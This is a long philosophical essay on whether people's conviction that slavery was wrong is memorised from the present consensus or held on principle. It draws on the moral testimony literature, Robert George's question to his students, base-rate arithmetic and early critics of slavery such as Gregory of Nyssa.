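# Whether moral convictions would survive without present-day knowledge: memorised values and principled commitments

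## What it means for a moral conviction to be memorised or principled

Almost everyone alive today is sure that slavery was wrong, but for long stretches of history many people, including thoughtful ones, did not think so. A child today hears the right answer years before she could have worked it out. She may have memorised it, as she did the fact that the earth goes round the sun, or she may hold it in a way that would have led her to it even if nobody had taught her. This distinction matters to moral epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come by their moral beliefs and whether those beliefs amount to knowledge. It also matters to moral psychology, which uses observation and experiment to study what people judge right or wrong and what sways them.

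Suppose Nora and Tomas both say that slavery was wrong. When asked why, Nora says that everybody knows it was, and that it was a terrible chapter in history. Tomas says that slavery puts one person wholly at the disposal of an owner, who may sell her, beat her or separate her from her children, regardless of what she wants. They then hear about a brickworks where labourers are working off a debt that the owner keeps raising and that their children will inherit. Nobody there calls it slavery. Tomas sees much the same thing wrong with it, while Nora waits to hear what other people think.

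Nora has a memorised conviction. She believes what she does because the people around her accept it, and if they accepted a different answer she would too, even if every morally relevant fact about slavery stayed the same. Tomas has a principled commitment because his belief follows from a general consideration that he understands and would apply to a case nobody had judged for him.

A principled commitment need not rest on exceptionless laws. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, finds it psychologically implausible that someone who judges a particular poisoning to be wrong deduces this from a universal rule of the form "whatever is D is wrong". He also notes that people are typically surer of the verdict than of the rule, because a counterexample, such as poisoning Hitler in 1939, could refute the rule without affecting the verdict. He thinks people recognise wrongness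 in particular cases much as they recognise rudeness or cruelty. Tomas could do the same and still count as principled, so long as he is responding to something about the brickworks and not to the name people give it.

John Stuart Mill drew this contrast in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who never hear an opinion disputed come to hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth", however true it is, and in time forget its meaning as well as its grounds. He thought believers felt the meaning of a creed most strongly while they were still fighting to establish it, and less once it had won. If he was right, people today should have a poor grasp of what it means to say that slavery is wrong, and why it is, since few moral views have won so completely. Mill also saw that someone who holds an opinion without grounds may abandon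 it at the first plausible argument, or may keep it as a prejudice that no argument can change. Stubbornness is therefore weak evidence of principle, since someone who never yields in debate might still hold a view only because the people around them do.

### Taking knowledge away

What separates Nora from Tomas is mostly what each would think in other conditions, so the definition needs a counterfactual. Write *F* for the facts of the case (who did what to whom, and what it was like for them), *A* for the person's abilities (to reason, to imagine, to feel for someone else) and *B* for her background knowledge, meaning what she knows besides the facts of the case. Let *V*(*F*, *A*, *B*) be the verdict she gives. Her conviction is robust with respect to some part *b* of her background knowledge when

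*V*(*F*, *A*, *B*) = *V*(*F*, *A*, *B* without *b*).

Her conviction is robust with respect to *b* if she would judge the same without *b*, given the same facts and abilities. Robustness is always relative to a particular *b*, so it makes little sense to ask whether someone would "still" think slavery wrong until we know what she would have lost.

Three parts of *B* matter here:

- the outcome, or how things turned out: that abolition came and lasted, and which side later generations came to admire;
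- the present consensus, or what most people now think;
- the stock examples and arguments: the diagram of the packed slave ship, Frederick Douglass's account of his own enslavement, the retort that no defender of slavery ever volunteered to be a slave.

A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. She can know every argument against a practice in a society where the arguments have persuaded hardly anyone, and she can know how a dispute ended without knowing what anyone thinks of it today. They also support a verdict in different ways. She can adopt the consensus without thinking at all, whereas knowing the outcome is more likely to distort her view of how the choice looked to the people who had to make it.

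The stock of arguments is the awkward item on the list, because understanding a good argument is a large part of holding a view on principle. Tomas may have got his argument from a book. If he loses the book, we could require him to find the argument himself, or only to recognise its force when someone presents it. Hardly anyone would pass the harder test for all their convictions. Many people who understand a proof of Pythagoras's theorem would never have come up with one, and we don't say they have merely memorised the result.

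Removing the consensus is also different from reversing it, and a conviction might survive the first but not the second. Someone who has lost the consensus faces an open question, whereas a white resident of Charleston in 1830 faced neighbours who confidently supported slavery and had ways of punishing dissent. The legal philosopher Robert George has this stronger change in mind when he asks students whether they would have opposed slavery.

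Moving people between eras can also change their non-moral beliefs. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, observes that cultures with false moral views in practice always teach a good deal of false non-moral information too, for instance that one race is less intelligent than another. If our traveller to Charleston absorbs that as well, a different verdict from her would not show that her present one is memorised, because her beliefs about the facts would have changed along with the background.

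We can't usefully ask what a person would think with no background knowledge at all, because she would be unable to make moral judgements. To judge slavery, she needs the ideas of a person, of owning and of forcing, all of which she learned from other people. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, describes a woman called Sara who has never come across the notion of ableism (roughly, prejudice against disabled people) and who hears from a trustworthy source that some remark was ableist. Sara can learn that the sentence is true, and maybe that it is some sort of criticism, but she can't learn that the remark is ableist, because she lacks the concept. Someone with no background knowledge would be like a newborn, who on Sliwa's account does not yet have a capacity for moral understanding, only the disposition to develop one.

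Reasons run out at about the same point. In *Outline of a Contextualist Moral Epistemology*, Timmons defends the view that a chain of justification may end in beliefs that, in the context, need no justification themselves. Tomas's chain presumably ends in a belief like "what she wants matters too". If we removed that belief along with everything else, he would have no verdict to give, robust or not. The abilities we agreed to hold fixed also came from somewhere, which is why it is so hard to exclude G. A. Cohen's worry about convictions that depend on where one was educated.

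### Eleanor and her friend

Most of the recent discussion starts from a case in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), by the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently noticed that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, she talks to a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes this because she knows the friend is generally reliable. Philosophers call this learning by testimony, which means taking somebody's word. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills calls it pure moral testimony when the speaker gives no supporting reasons.

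If the friend is right, Eleanor has a true belief from a good source, but many readers feel that something is missing. Giving her a reason does not obviously fix this. In a fuller version, the friend, Mary, adds that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. Eleanor can now repeat the reason, but she doesn't know what to say when someone brings up fish, or animals kept in better conditions.

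What Eleanor lacks, according to Hills, is moral understanding. Let *p* be the moral claim and *q* the reason why it is true. To understand why *p*, a person must judge that *p* and that *q* is why, and must be able, in the right sort of circumstances, to do six things:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude that *p*, or probably *p*, from the information that *q*;
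4. conclude that *p′*, or probably *p′*, from the information that *q′*, where *p′* and *q′* are similar to *p* and *q* without being identical to them;
5. give *q* as the explanation when she has only *p*;
6. give *q′* as the explanation when she has only *p′*.

If *p* is slavery and *p′* is the brickworks, Nora may well have the first ability and could learn to fake the second. The fourth and sixth are much harder to fake, since they require an answer about a case she has not met. In 2009 Hills held that each ability was necessary for moral understanding, and suspected that together they might be sufficient. Abilities come with practice, so on Hills's account a friend can't usually give someone moral understanding in a sentence, any more than she could give them the ability to swim. In *Moral testimony* (2019), Hills distinguished two kinds of teaching: transmission, where the pupil takes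 the teacher's word and gets second-hand knowledge, and propagation, where the pupil ends up knowing first-hand. Nora's schooling in the subject was presumably transmission.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that when there is something wrong with getting a moral view from someone else, relying on testimony is never in itself what is wrong. She starts with an ordinary case of asking for advice. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his wealthier parents to pay more than hers. They would gain if the answer were yes, so they don't trust their own judgement and ask a friend. This seems sensible, and it is a case of taking someone's word on a moral question, so a blanket objection to doing so must be wrong.

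Hills had already objected that a person taking advice weighs it critically and uses it to guide her own reflection, whereas Eleanor just believes what she hears. Sliwa replies that the couple should sometimes avoid more reflection, because if self-interest is distorting their judgement, further thought may distort it more. This seems right to me as far as blame is concerned.

What, then, is wrong with Eleanor? Sliwa's diagnosis is controversy. Thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about meat, so a friend who is reliable in general need not be reliable on this, and had Eleanor happened to ask a different friend she would have come away with the opposite belief. The same would hold of a buyer who picked one expert to believe in a heated dispute over whether a painting was a real Monet. (In other cases the trouble is that the person should not have needed to ask, like the man who phones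 a friend to find out whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining his suit, or that she only wants someone to blame.)

Slavery is not controversial now, so the diagnosis doesn't count against Nora's taking other people's word about it. In the 1830s it was controversial, and a Nora who formed her beliefs in the same way would have been in Eleanor's position or a worse one. The defence of her deference works, but it depends on the present consensus, which is one of the things we wanted to remove.

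Sliwa gave a different account in 2017, in which the gap between Eleanor and Mary is simply that Mary knows more. Mary can tell apart many ways in which farming might be cruel (crowding, bad feed, separation from the young, a frightening death) and knows which of them occur, while Eleanor knows only that some cruelty occurs. Weeks of conversation could close the gap, so enough testimony can give understanding after all. Working out the conclusion alone does not guarantee understanding. Yasmin half-remembers a documentary that mentioned cruelty to animals and infers for herself that eating them is wrong, but she still understands very little. If this is correct, memorised and principled convictions are the ends of a scale, and most people are probably somewhere along it.

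The same article contains what looks like the best counterexample to the list of six abilities. Julie is honest and kind, and she does the right thing in any situation she meets because she responds to the features that make it right. When asked to explain, she shrugs and says "it's just the right thing to do." She is not much good with abstract scenarios. Sliwa thinks Julie still has deep moral understanding, and it is hard to disagree. It would be odd to group her with Nora, since Julie responds to the situation rather than the accepted answer. So being unable to give a reason does not make a conviction memorised. Explaining a conviction fluently does not make it principled either, as Sliwa mentions philosophers who reason superbly about fairness but miss the inequality between men and women in front of them.

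Harman grants, at least for argument's sake, that deferring to someone else on a moral question may be second best, but she insists that it can still give knowledge. Her example is Kevin, a lecturer who can't decide whether to fail a student with serious trouble at home. He writes to an experienced colleague, who is in a hurry and replies only that it would be wrong to fail the student. Kevin now knows that it would be wrong, though she hasn't explained why. Harman adds that deferring is sometimes more responsible, for people who know they judge such things badly or who lack the experience to see the problem.

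The wider dispute is not settled. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, thinks moderate suspicion of moral testimony is correct but that the main explanations for it fail, including the one that appeals to understanding. By contrast, Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, asks philosophers to take seriously the idea that all justification for moral belief begins with testimony. The modest claim that a person can know something moral on another's word is enough here, and it looks secure.

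### True by rote, false on principle

Whether a conviction is memorised or principled is a separate question from whether it is true. People hold both true and false convictions in each way, so a memorised conviction is not necessarily a bad one.

| | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Nora, who says slavery is wrong because everyone around her does | Her counterpart in a slaveholding town, who says it is acceptable because everyone around her does |
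| Principled | Tomas, who can say what is wrong with slavery and spots it in the brickworks | A slaveholder who thinks victors may enslave the defeated, and applies this to himself |

Harman takes the example of the slaveholder from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. As she understands it, ancient slavery was based on conquest, not race. The slaveholder knows that a slave's life is horrible and thinks himself lucky that his side won. He believes that if it had lost, his captors would have done no wrong in enslaving him. The standard retort, "how would you like it?", doesn't change his mind because he already applies the same rule to himself, even against his own interest.

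He is an imperfect example, since he may have taken the principle about conquest from his neighbours as uncritically as Nora took hers, and nobody has ever offered him an argument against it. Harman's Carl is a clearer one. Carl belongs to a Mafia family and believes that loyalty is the only value of any moral importance. He kills a shopkeeper who won't pay for protection, and thinks it his duty. He knows that most people disagree, and thinks they have fallen for a sentimental idea that strangers matter. His belief about loyalty is a general consideration that he applies without help from the wider consensus, though it is appalling. Neither man has moral understanding in Hills's sense, because nobody can understand why something is so when it isn't, but a commitment can be principled without being correct.

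The top row raises the question of justification. Williamson rejects a familiar argument that Nora's belief can't be knowledge because she would have accepted slavery if she had grown up in a society that did, which makes her way of forming the belief unreliable. He points out that if she had grown up among people who were certain that the earth is flat, she would have believed that too, yet nobody concludes that she doesn't know the earth is round. An imaginable society in which she goes wrong undermines her knowledge only if it is close enough to her actual situation. A critic who claims that the slaveholding society is close and the flat-earth one is distant may be assuming the ignorance he wants to prove.

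The two may not be equally distant. Legal slavery in the United States ended only in 1865, and its defenders knew most of what we know about what a whipping does. Still, the parallel shows that a belief can come from upbringing and be knowledge. It doesn't show that the belief is robust, since Nora's knowledge that the earth is round would not survive a flat-earth childhood either.

Nora's counterpart in the slaveholding town trusted her elders just as Nora did. If testimony can justify true moral beliefs, it should sometimes justify false ones too. Harman sees that this is a problem for her, because she also holds that false moral views do not excuse wrongdoing. She responds, in a proposal she calls speculative, that false moral testimony never justifies belief because it conflicts with evidence everyone has. On this proposal, ordinary life gives everyone a great deal of evidence for the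 moral truth. For instance, the badness of one's own pain is evidence that other people's pain matters. True testimony agrees with that evidence and can give knowledge. Every belief in the right-hand column is therefore unjustified, however responsibly its owner came by it.

That seems too strong. Harman points to people from racist or sexist cultures who realise, without anyone teaching them, that what they learned is wrong. Their example shows that some people can find the evidence, but it doesn't follow that for everyone else the evidence outweighs the word of every adult they trust. Either way, the left-hand column stays the same. Nora can be justified in believing that slavery is wrong, and can know it, without understanding why nearly as well as Tomas does.

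### Judging rightly and acting rightly

The discussion so far has been about judgement. A person can judge slavery wrong without acting against it, or act against it without judging it wrong.

Mill's example was the Christians of his own day. He thought they sincerely believed that the poor are blessed and that they should love their neighbours as themselves, but that hardly one in a thousand guided his conduct by these doctrines. They followed the custom of their nation or class instead, and obeyed the doctrines only as far as other people usually did. Mill blamed the way they held these beliefs, which they had always heard praised and never heard discussed. That may be part of the explanation, but fear and convenience can also stop someone who understands the reasons for a belief very well from acting on it.

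In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing, as everyone has taught him, that this is a sin. He acts rightly, against a conviction that is memorised and false. Sliwa (2016) counts him among agents with false moral convictions, and holds that an action has moral worth only when the agent knows it is right and does it out of concern for doing right. On this view Huck's action has no moral worth, which readers who admire him may find hard to accept.

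Hills makes a related distinction between right action and morally worthy action, which is right action for the right reasons. She starts from Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give correct change, one from duty and one because honesty is good for business. Then she adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. His motives may be fine, but on her view his act lacks moral worth because he did not choose it for the reasons that make it right. Waggoner (2025), in *Idealization in Moral Understanding*, argues that someone can understand less and act better.

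The definition of robustness above covers only verdicts. A person could lose every item on the list (the outcome, the consensus and the arguments) and still judge slavery wrong, yet say nothing against it at dinner in Charleston. Evidence of her verdict therefore doesn't show how she would have acted.

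## Asking students whether they would have opposed slavery

Robert P. George, a legal philosopher at Princeton University, sometimes asks his students what position they would have taken on slavery if they had been white and living in the South before abolition. On 2 July 2020 he described their answers in five posts on Twitter, three of which the blog Never Yet Melted reproduced. "They all would have been abolitionists!" he wrote. By his account, every student claimed they would have spoken out bravely and worked tirelessly against slavery.

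The rest of the thread is in Upworthy's *Professor asks students what they would have done if they were white*. George called the students' answer "nonsense". He thought that hardly any of them, or of the rest of us, would have opposed slavery openly or done anything to free the slaves. Most would have gone along, and many would have supported the system and enjoyed its benefits. He therefore tells students that he will believe them on one condition. They must show that they have already defended "unpopular victims of injustice whose very humanity is denied", and that when they did so they knew that

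1. their peers would like them less for it;
2. powerful people and institutions would loathe and ridicule them;
3. many of their friends would abandon them;
4. people would call them nasty names;
5. they might lose valuable professional opportunities.

He wants evidence that they have taken a personal risk for a cause that is unpopular in "elite sectors of our culture today".

This is a teacher's anecdote, not a survey. George doesn't report how many students he has asked, and a student whose professor asks her this has reason to give the answer that makes her look good. In an article for the newspaper *Deseret*, which FAIR's *A genuine Independence* excerpts, he wrote that most of the thousands of students he had taught in 37 years "believe what they think they are supposed to believe". In other words, he thinks most of their convictions are memorised, presumably including the one about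 slavery.

### What the student takes with her

Whether George or his students are right depends on who we imagine living in the South. Suppose we send Tomas and Nora to Charleston in 1830.

Nora and Tomas might arrive in the past as adults who remember everything they know now. Both would then judge slavery wrong, since they would know that abolition came and that later generations were glad of it. I suspect many students imagine something like this, and if so, they are right about how they would judge slavery. But their answer is uninformative, because it would be as true of Nora as of Tomas.

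The students might instead keep their principles and abilities but lose their knowledge of the outcome, the present consensus and the stock arguments. This version of the question bears most directly on whether their convictions are robust, and we would expect the students to differ in their answers, as they did over the brickworks.

The students might instead keep only their temperaments and grow up in Charleston from birth. Ocean State Current's *One Way to Gauge Who You Would Have Been*, a sympathetic response to George by a conservative writer, shows that this version settles little. If conservatism is an inborn caution about social change, today's conservatives would probably have been on the wrong side. But the writer thinks that an attachment to liberty and traditional religion might be just as inborn, and that some people are conservatives today because they like going against the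 culture around them. So the same man could defend slavery or oppose it, depending on which of his traits we send back. Temperament has no political content of its own, and in Charleston he would have got his politics from his parents and neighbours.

Finally, they might keep nothing, so that "you" just means some white Southerner. The answer is then the proportion of white Southerners who opposed slavery, and it has nothing to do with Nora or Tomas. George's remark that most of us would have gone along is most plausible on this reading, or on the one where only temperament survives. He and his students could both be right, because they could be answering different questions.

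The date also matters, because "before abolition" covers a long time. According to *There Was Another South*, a historian's essay in American Heritage, the leading Virginians of the early republic excused slavery as an evil that was very hard to get rid of, and Southerners began to defend it widely as a positive good only in the 1830s. A student who imagines growing up in Virginia in 1790 would have heard her elders admit that something was wrong, but she would have been much less likely to hear this in 1850.

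Grynaviski and Munger (2017) study this change in *Reconstructing Racism*, and their version of the question is more useful than George's in one respect. They ask how slave owners could justify, to themselves and to outsiders, the belief that a morally good person could own slaves. They argue that racism provided this justification and also protected the legal and economic value of the owners' property. In their account, one form of racism portrayed Africans as less than fully human and so in need of an owner's care, much as children need a father's, which presented keeping slaves as a duty.

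Tomas could therefore keep his principles and still fail to oppose slavery, as we would expect from Harman's point about false non-moral teaching. A boy who grew up with that story could go on believing that what another person wants matters, and think that slavery respected this as far as possible, since parents overrule small children for their own good. A conscientious student might even have been easier to persuade to support slavery than a cynical one, because the story would have made supporting it seem kind.

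George asks students to imagine being white, which also excludes the perspective of enslaved people, for whom slavery was easiest to judge. They did not need a theory to object to it, and some ran away. The historian Joseph Yannielli notes in the Princeton & Slavery Project's *Visionary Dreams* that Princeton residents placed at least 28 newspaper advertisements for runaway slaves between 1774 and 1818.

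### What a yes is worth

George's scepticism can be put as a calculation. Let *O* mean that a student would have been an open opponent of slavery. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells us how far her answer should move us:

odds of *O* after the answer = odds of *O* before it × *P*(yes | *O*) / *P*(yes | not *O*)

The fraction compares how likely she is to say yes if she would have opposed slavery with how likely she is to say yes if she wouldn't have. When everybody says yes, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The students may be sincere, but their answers can't help us identify which of them are right.

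A trait that was more common among opponents of slavery than among other people would help predict who opposed it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 white Southerner in 100 openly opposed slavery, and that half of the opponents and one in twenty of the others had some trait, such as a record of defying friends on a matter of principle. Out of 10,000 people, 50 of the 100 opponents and 495 of the 9,900 others would have the trait. A person with the trait would then have a 50 in 545 chance of being an opponent, or about 9 per cent. That is about nine times the chance for white Southerners as a whole, but she would still probably go along with slavery.

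The result depends on both assumptions:

| Open opponents among white Southerners | Trait equally common in both groups | Ten times commoner among opponents | A hundred times commoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% | 92% |

George offers to credit the claims of students who pass his test. On his own premises this is too generous, though he doesn't mention the difficulty. If only the tiniest fraction of people would have spoken up, passing the test has to be very strong evidence before he should believe anyone. If the fraction were 1 in 100, people who would have opposed slavery would have to be 99 times as likely as others to pass, just to give a student who passes an even chance of being one of them. It is hard to believe that any fact about someone's conduct at a modern university predicts her conduct in antebellum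 Charleston that well.

It is unclear whether 1 in 100 is close to the true figure. The essay in American Heritage describes the number of Southern opponents of slavery in the years up to the Civil War as "impossible to ascertain", and the figures that exist differ widely. When the Virginia legislature debated slavery in January 1832, after Nat Turner's slave revolt, three quarters of its members owned slaves. Yet by one historian's count, 60 of the 134 delegates, or 45 per cent, consistently favoured measures that would eventually end slavery. At that base rate, the tenfold trait would give a chance of 89 per cent.

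The antislavery societies of the 1830s had about a quarter of a million members and, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *Organizing against Slavery*, existed only in the North. In the presidential election of 1860, Abraham Lincoln, whose party opposed the spread of slavery, was not on the ballot in ten of the fifteen slave states. He was on the ballot in Kentucky and Virginia, where he won about 1 per cent of the vote. The Kentucky figure is especially relevant to *open* opposition because the state's constitution required men to vote aloud, as First Vote's *Why Kentucky?* explains. Lincoln's vote is still a rough measure of opposition to slavery, because plenty of people who disliked slavery had reasons to vote for someone else, women could not vote at all, and a vote for Lincoln was not a vote for abolition.

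Much of the gap between 1 per cent and 45 per cent comes from what we count as opposition. Robert J. Breckinridge, a Kentucky minister who owned slaves, got a meeting in Lexington in 1849 to resolve that hereditary slavery was contrary to the rights of mankind. *Robert J. Breckinridge and the Slavery Controversy in Kentucky in 1849* (Howard, 1979) recounts that he also attacked abolitionism as a danger to society, wanted to ship freed people to Liberia, and wrote that emancipation mattered less than keeping Kentucky for the white race. If Breckinridge counts as an opponent, opponents were not so rare. But when George's students say they would have been abolitionists, they have in mind a different kind of person, who was very rare.

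George could also have given his students a base rate from Princeton itself. In September 1835, about sixty Princeton undergraduates, almost a third of the college, marched to a Black family's house where a white abolitionist was holding a meeting. They seized him, burned his papers, paraded him to the edge of town while people in the crowd called for a lynching, and chased him into the woods. Yannielli, who describes the attack for the Princeton & Slavery Project, adds that the student debating societies repeatedly debated abolition in the first half of the century and consistently voted against immediate emancipation. Many of these students came from the South, but many did not, and all of them were unusually well educated for their time.

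This arithmetic gives the chance of opposing slavery for someone when all we know is that she is a white Southerner with a certain trait. It doesn't apply to Tomas if he arrives in Charleston with his principles intact. A student who objects that she isn't a random white Southerner has a point, but she then needs to explain what would have made her different, and it can't be something she could have learned only after 1865.

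### A Southerner brought to the present

In *Don't Be An Asch-Hole*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander reverses the thought experiment by imagining a white Southerner from the early 1800s brought to the present. (The title refers to Solomon Asch, the psychologist known for his experiments on conformity.) Nearly everyone the man knows accepts slavery, as did the Romans and Israelites he reads about. We tell him that practically everybody now thinks slavery is wrong, and let him live here for a few years. Alexander doubts that the man would learn many new facts, but can't imagine him staying in favour of slavery for very long.

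He might change his mind purely out of conformity, in which case he would change it back as soon as he got home. Or living among people who take the wrongness of slavery for granted might let him notice good arguments he had brushed aside, and he would go home a little wiser than his neighbours. Alexander leaves this open. If it is conformity, that is uncomfortable for us too, since the pressure that changed his mind in a few years has been acting on us all our lives.

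I think the visitor would learn more than Alexander claims. Much of the case against abolition consisted of predictions. Around 1800 Nicholas Biddle, a Princeton student who later ran the Second Bank of the United States, wrote an essay arguing that freed slaves would starve or turn to crime, that they would side with foreign invaders, and that the country would be helpless against its European rivals. A visitor who believed all this would learn that the United States had abolished slavery and become the richest and most powerful country in the world. He could stop defending slavery for that reason, without changing his moral outlook or conforming to anyone.

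Sending him home is also an imperfect test. It removes the social pressure of the present, but he will remember that a whole future society condemned what his neighbours are doing, and that memory is background knowledge. If he holds firm in Charleston, he may be relying on it as Eleanor relied on her friend. To find out whether he had understood anything, we would have to make him forget the visit and see whether he could still say what was wrong with the auction down the street.

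Alexander also suggests an approach that avoids this problem. Perhaps a clever enough Southerner could stay at home, imagine a world where everyone was certain that slavery was terrible, and ask himself how bad he would feel about having defended it. An imaginary consensus isn't evidence, so anything he learned would have to come from reasons he already had but had been ignoring.

Alexander tried this on himself. He imagined waking up from a simulation to hear that nobody in the real world accepted abortion, and felt that he would still argue for it. When he imagined a world where nobody ate meat or excused factory farming, he could think of almost nothing to say in his own defence. The first reader to comment had supported abortion rights, but came away opposed after imagining having to explain that position to a future society that rejected it.

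The exercise can lead someone to give up a conviction, but two people can try it on the same question and reach opposite conclusions. Alexander admits that he could imagine feeling foolish for having been a liberal and equally foolish for having flirted with conservatism, depending on who was running the simulation. The exercise is a decent way to find out which of one's views depend on the company one keeps, but it doesn't reliably show which of them are true.

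### What George's conditions pick out

All five of George's conditions concern the personal consequences of taking a stand. A student can meet them only by having acted in public, so they test courage at least as much as belief. This is a fair reply to the students, who claimed they would have spoken out. But George had asked what their *position* would have been, and someone can hold a position without speaking out.

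Historians have found a lot of silent opposition. Christopher Leslie Brown, who studies British abolitionism, says in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview, that there is a wide gap between holding a view and acting on it, and that it is unusual for people to mobilise around what they think is ethical. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain who learned about the slave trade were horrified by it and did nothing. Brown compares them with people today who know that meat production is cruel and eat meat anyway. At Princeton in 1856 an undergraduate told his father that the few abolitionists on campus had "sense enough to keep their principles to themselves". Those students would have failed George's test, even though they had reached the right verdict in a hostile place, which is exactly what we wanted to know about. (People who are confident of their own courage are often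 wrong about that too, as predictions about Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments suggest.)

The test can also go wrong in the other direction. A student who defended slavery at Princeton today would lose friends, attract ridicule and damage her career. She would meet all five conditions, and only George's requirement that the cause be that of real victims would disqualify her. Willingness to accept such losses shows that a person is serious about a view, but Mill's stubborn believer is also serious, and cranks often accept losses for their views.

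Whether a view is unpopular also depends on where it is held. George specifies the elite parts of American culture, but most students belong to other communities as well, and a view that loses them friends on campus may be the one they learned at home. George, for example, told an interviewer for Plough that his mother recruited him to the movement against abortion when he was an adolescent in West Virginia, and that he has held the view for as long as he has thought about the subject. That doesn't show that his conviction is memorised. He also recalls that as a small boy, before he had heard of abortion, it was clear to him that his mother was carrying babies when she was pregnant with his younger brothers, which is at least a reason of his own. But we can't infer from his willingness to defend the view at Princeton whether he would have reached it in a different family.

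In the thread, George doesn't name the victims whose humanity people now deny, and his readers suggested their own. The writer in Ocean State Current thought the description fitted opponents of abortion conspicuously well. George has said similar things about abortion elsewhere. BreakPoint, a Christian commentary site, quotes him comparing people who call a fetus a parasite with the propagandists who prepare the way for genocide. His list of victims also includes the homeless, the disabled and the mentally disturbed, whom he spoke of in a 2018 lecture on human rights reported by America Magazine (2018).

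Other readers suggested different present-day victims. Zlotnick (2020), in *Professor Schools White Students on How They Would React If They Lived During Slavery*, named people who face racist systems or are still enslaved. Commenters on Bored Panda's *Professor Asked His Students What Would They Have Done In Slavery Times* proposed child labourers in China and animals.

This disagreement affects who passes. Suppose a student has lost friends and a job offer by campaigning against abortion. A reader who thinks a fetus is a person will say she has done what George asked for. A reader who doesn't may admire her nerve but deny that she has stood up for any victim, or may think she is overlooking the pregnant woman's claims. The two readers agree about what she did and what she lost by doing it. To mark the test, George must already know which unpopular groups are being wronged. A white Southerner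 in 1830 could have used the same test and given an abolitionist no credit, because he would not have agreed that slavery was unjust.

### Blaming the dead

Suppose a student accepts all this and concludes that she would probably have gone along with slavery. Bierson (2020), in *Judgment, Condemnation, and Historical Context*, sets out an argument that she should at least temper her outrage at the people who did. We generally think it inappropriate to blame someone for what we expect we might have done in their situation, because it is hypocritical. The student isn't morally exceptional among her contemporaries, so she has no good reason to think that she would have been exceptional among theirs.

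Bierson thinks that since the slaveholders did something evil and we are probably no better than they were, we should conclude that we may be much worse than we thought. In his view, people usually make the mistake of assuming that they are decent and probably no better than the slaveholders, and then inferring that the slaveholders can't have been so bad. He suspects that we hold many of our most self-righteous beliefs because they win us the approval of people we admire. George says something similar about his students, but Bierson includes himself.

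His version works only if the slaveholders were responsible for their mistake. We don't blame a seventeenth-century surgeon for operating with dirty instruments, because he didn't know about germs. If ignorance excuses the surgeon, why doesn't it excuse a planter who never learned that slavery was wrong? Bierson gives two answers. The first comes from Harman, who follows the philosopher Nomy Arpaly in holding that people are to blame when they care too little about what matters morally. On this view, the surgeon may care about his patients as much as anyone could, but failing to see anything wrong with owning people is a way of not caring about them.

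Elizabeth Anscombe accepted that moral ignorance is sometimes an excuse. Her example is an executioner who privately knows that a man condemned after a fair trial is innocent. If the best theologians can't agree about what the executioner should do, we can hardly blame him for getting it wrong. But she thought such cases were very rare, because ordinary reason lets everyone grasp the main outline of morality. Bierson counts the evil of chattel slavery as part of that outline, though he concedes that child soldiers are a hard case for any view this strict. Planters' sons raise a similar difficulty because, although they were not child soldiers, they also didn't choose who taught them.

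Even if Bierson is right about responsibility, the norm against hypocritical blame can't be as broad as the argument requires. A man enslaved on a Carolina plantation might think that he would probably have kept slaves himself if he had been born to the owner's parents and had the owner's schooling. He may well be right. If the norm covered everything a person would have done with a different birth, he would have no standing to blame the man who owns him, which is absurd. Hypocrisy must depend on something closer to what the person is actually like, such as whether she does the same sort of thing herself or would be ready to do it if she got the chance. A student can put her odds of having been an abolitionist at 9 per cent and still blame the slaveholder, provided she isn't making excuses for something similar today.

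## People who condemned slavery before most others did

Some people condemned slavery while nearly everyone around them accepted it. They didn't know that abolition would come, and they had no consensus like ours to rely on, so their writings are better evidence than a classroom answer to George's question about whether anyone could reach this conviction without present-day knowledge. We can learn from them how they reached it, and since each had contemporaries who started from the same beliefs, we can also see where the others' reasoning stopped. We can't learn how common such people were, because we selected these cases for having reached the conviction.

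### One verse of Genesis, two conclusions

In the late fourth century, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now central Turkey, condemned slaveholding in *In Ecclesiasten Homiliae*, his sermons on Ecclesiastes. He treated the speaker's boasts about his house, vines and swimming pools as lesser vanities, but the boast of buying slaves appalled him. God made human beings in his own image, Gregory argued, and gave them rule over birds, fish and cattle but not over one another, so anyone who buys a slave claims an authority that God never granted. He asked what price the buyer had paid for the image of God. If moths ate the deed of sale or a drop of water washed the writing away, he said, nothing would show that one man was the master, since both breathe the same air, feel the same grief and fear, and turn to the same dust.

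Breedlove and Fogleman (2024), in *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*, find three premises in this: human beings share one nature, that nature is free, and God put them in charge of the non-rational creatures. The first hardly depends on Genesis, since a pagan who had never heard of the image of God could have followed the argument about the moths.

Other Christians shared Gregory's premises but still defended slavery. His elder brother Basil the Great, who had much the same upbringing, agreed in *On the Holy Spirit* that no one is a slave by nature. But he added that a man who lacks the intelligence to govern himself is better off as someone else's property, like a boat with a steersman. A generation later, Augustine quoted the same verse as Gregory in *City of God* and also inferred from it that God did not intend man to rule over man. But he argued that sin had changed this. He held that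 slavery was a penalty God justly imposed, and that slaves should serve their masters with good will until all unrighteousness passed away.

Basil and Augustine each knew something that gave him reason to doubt the belief he had added. Basil wrote that people also become slaves through war and poverty, which affect the wise as well as the foolish. Augustine noticed that many wicked masters have religious men as their slaves, which is odd if slavery is a punishment for sin. He could reconcile the two only by saying that it is worse to be the slave of a lust than of a man. Neither belief would have persuaded many people unless they already lived with slavery and were looking for a reason why God allowed it.

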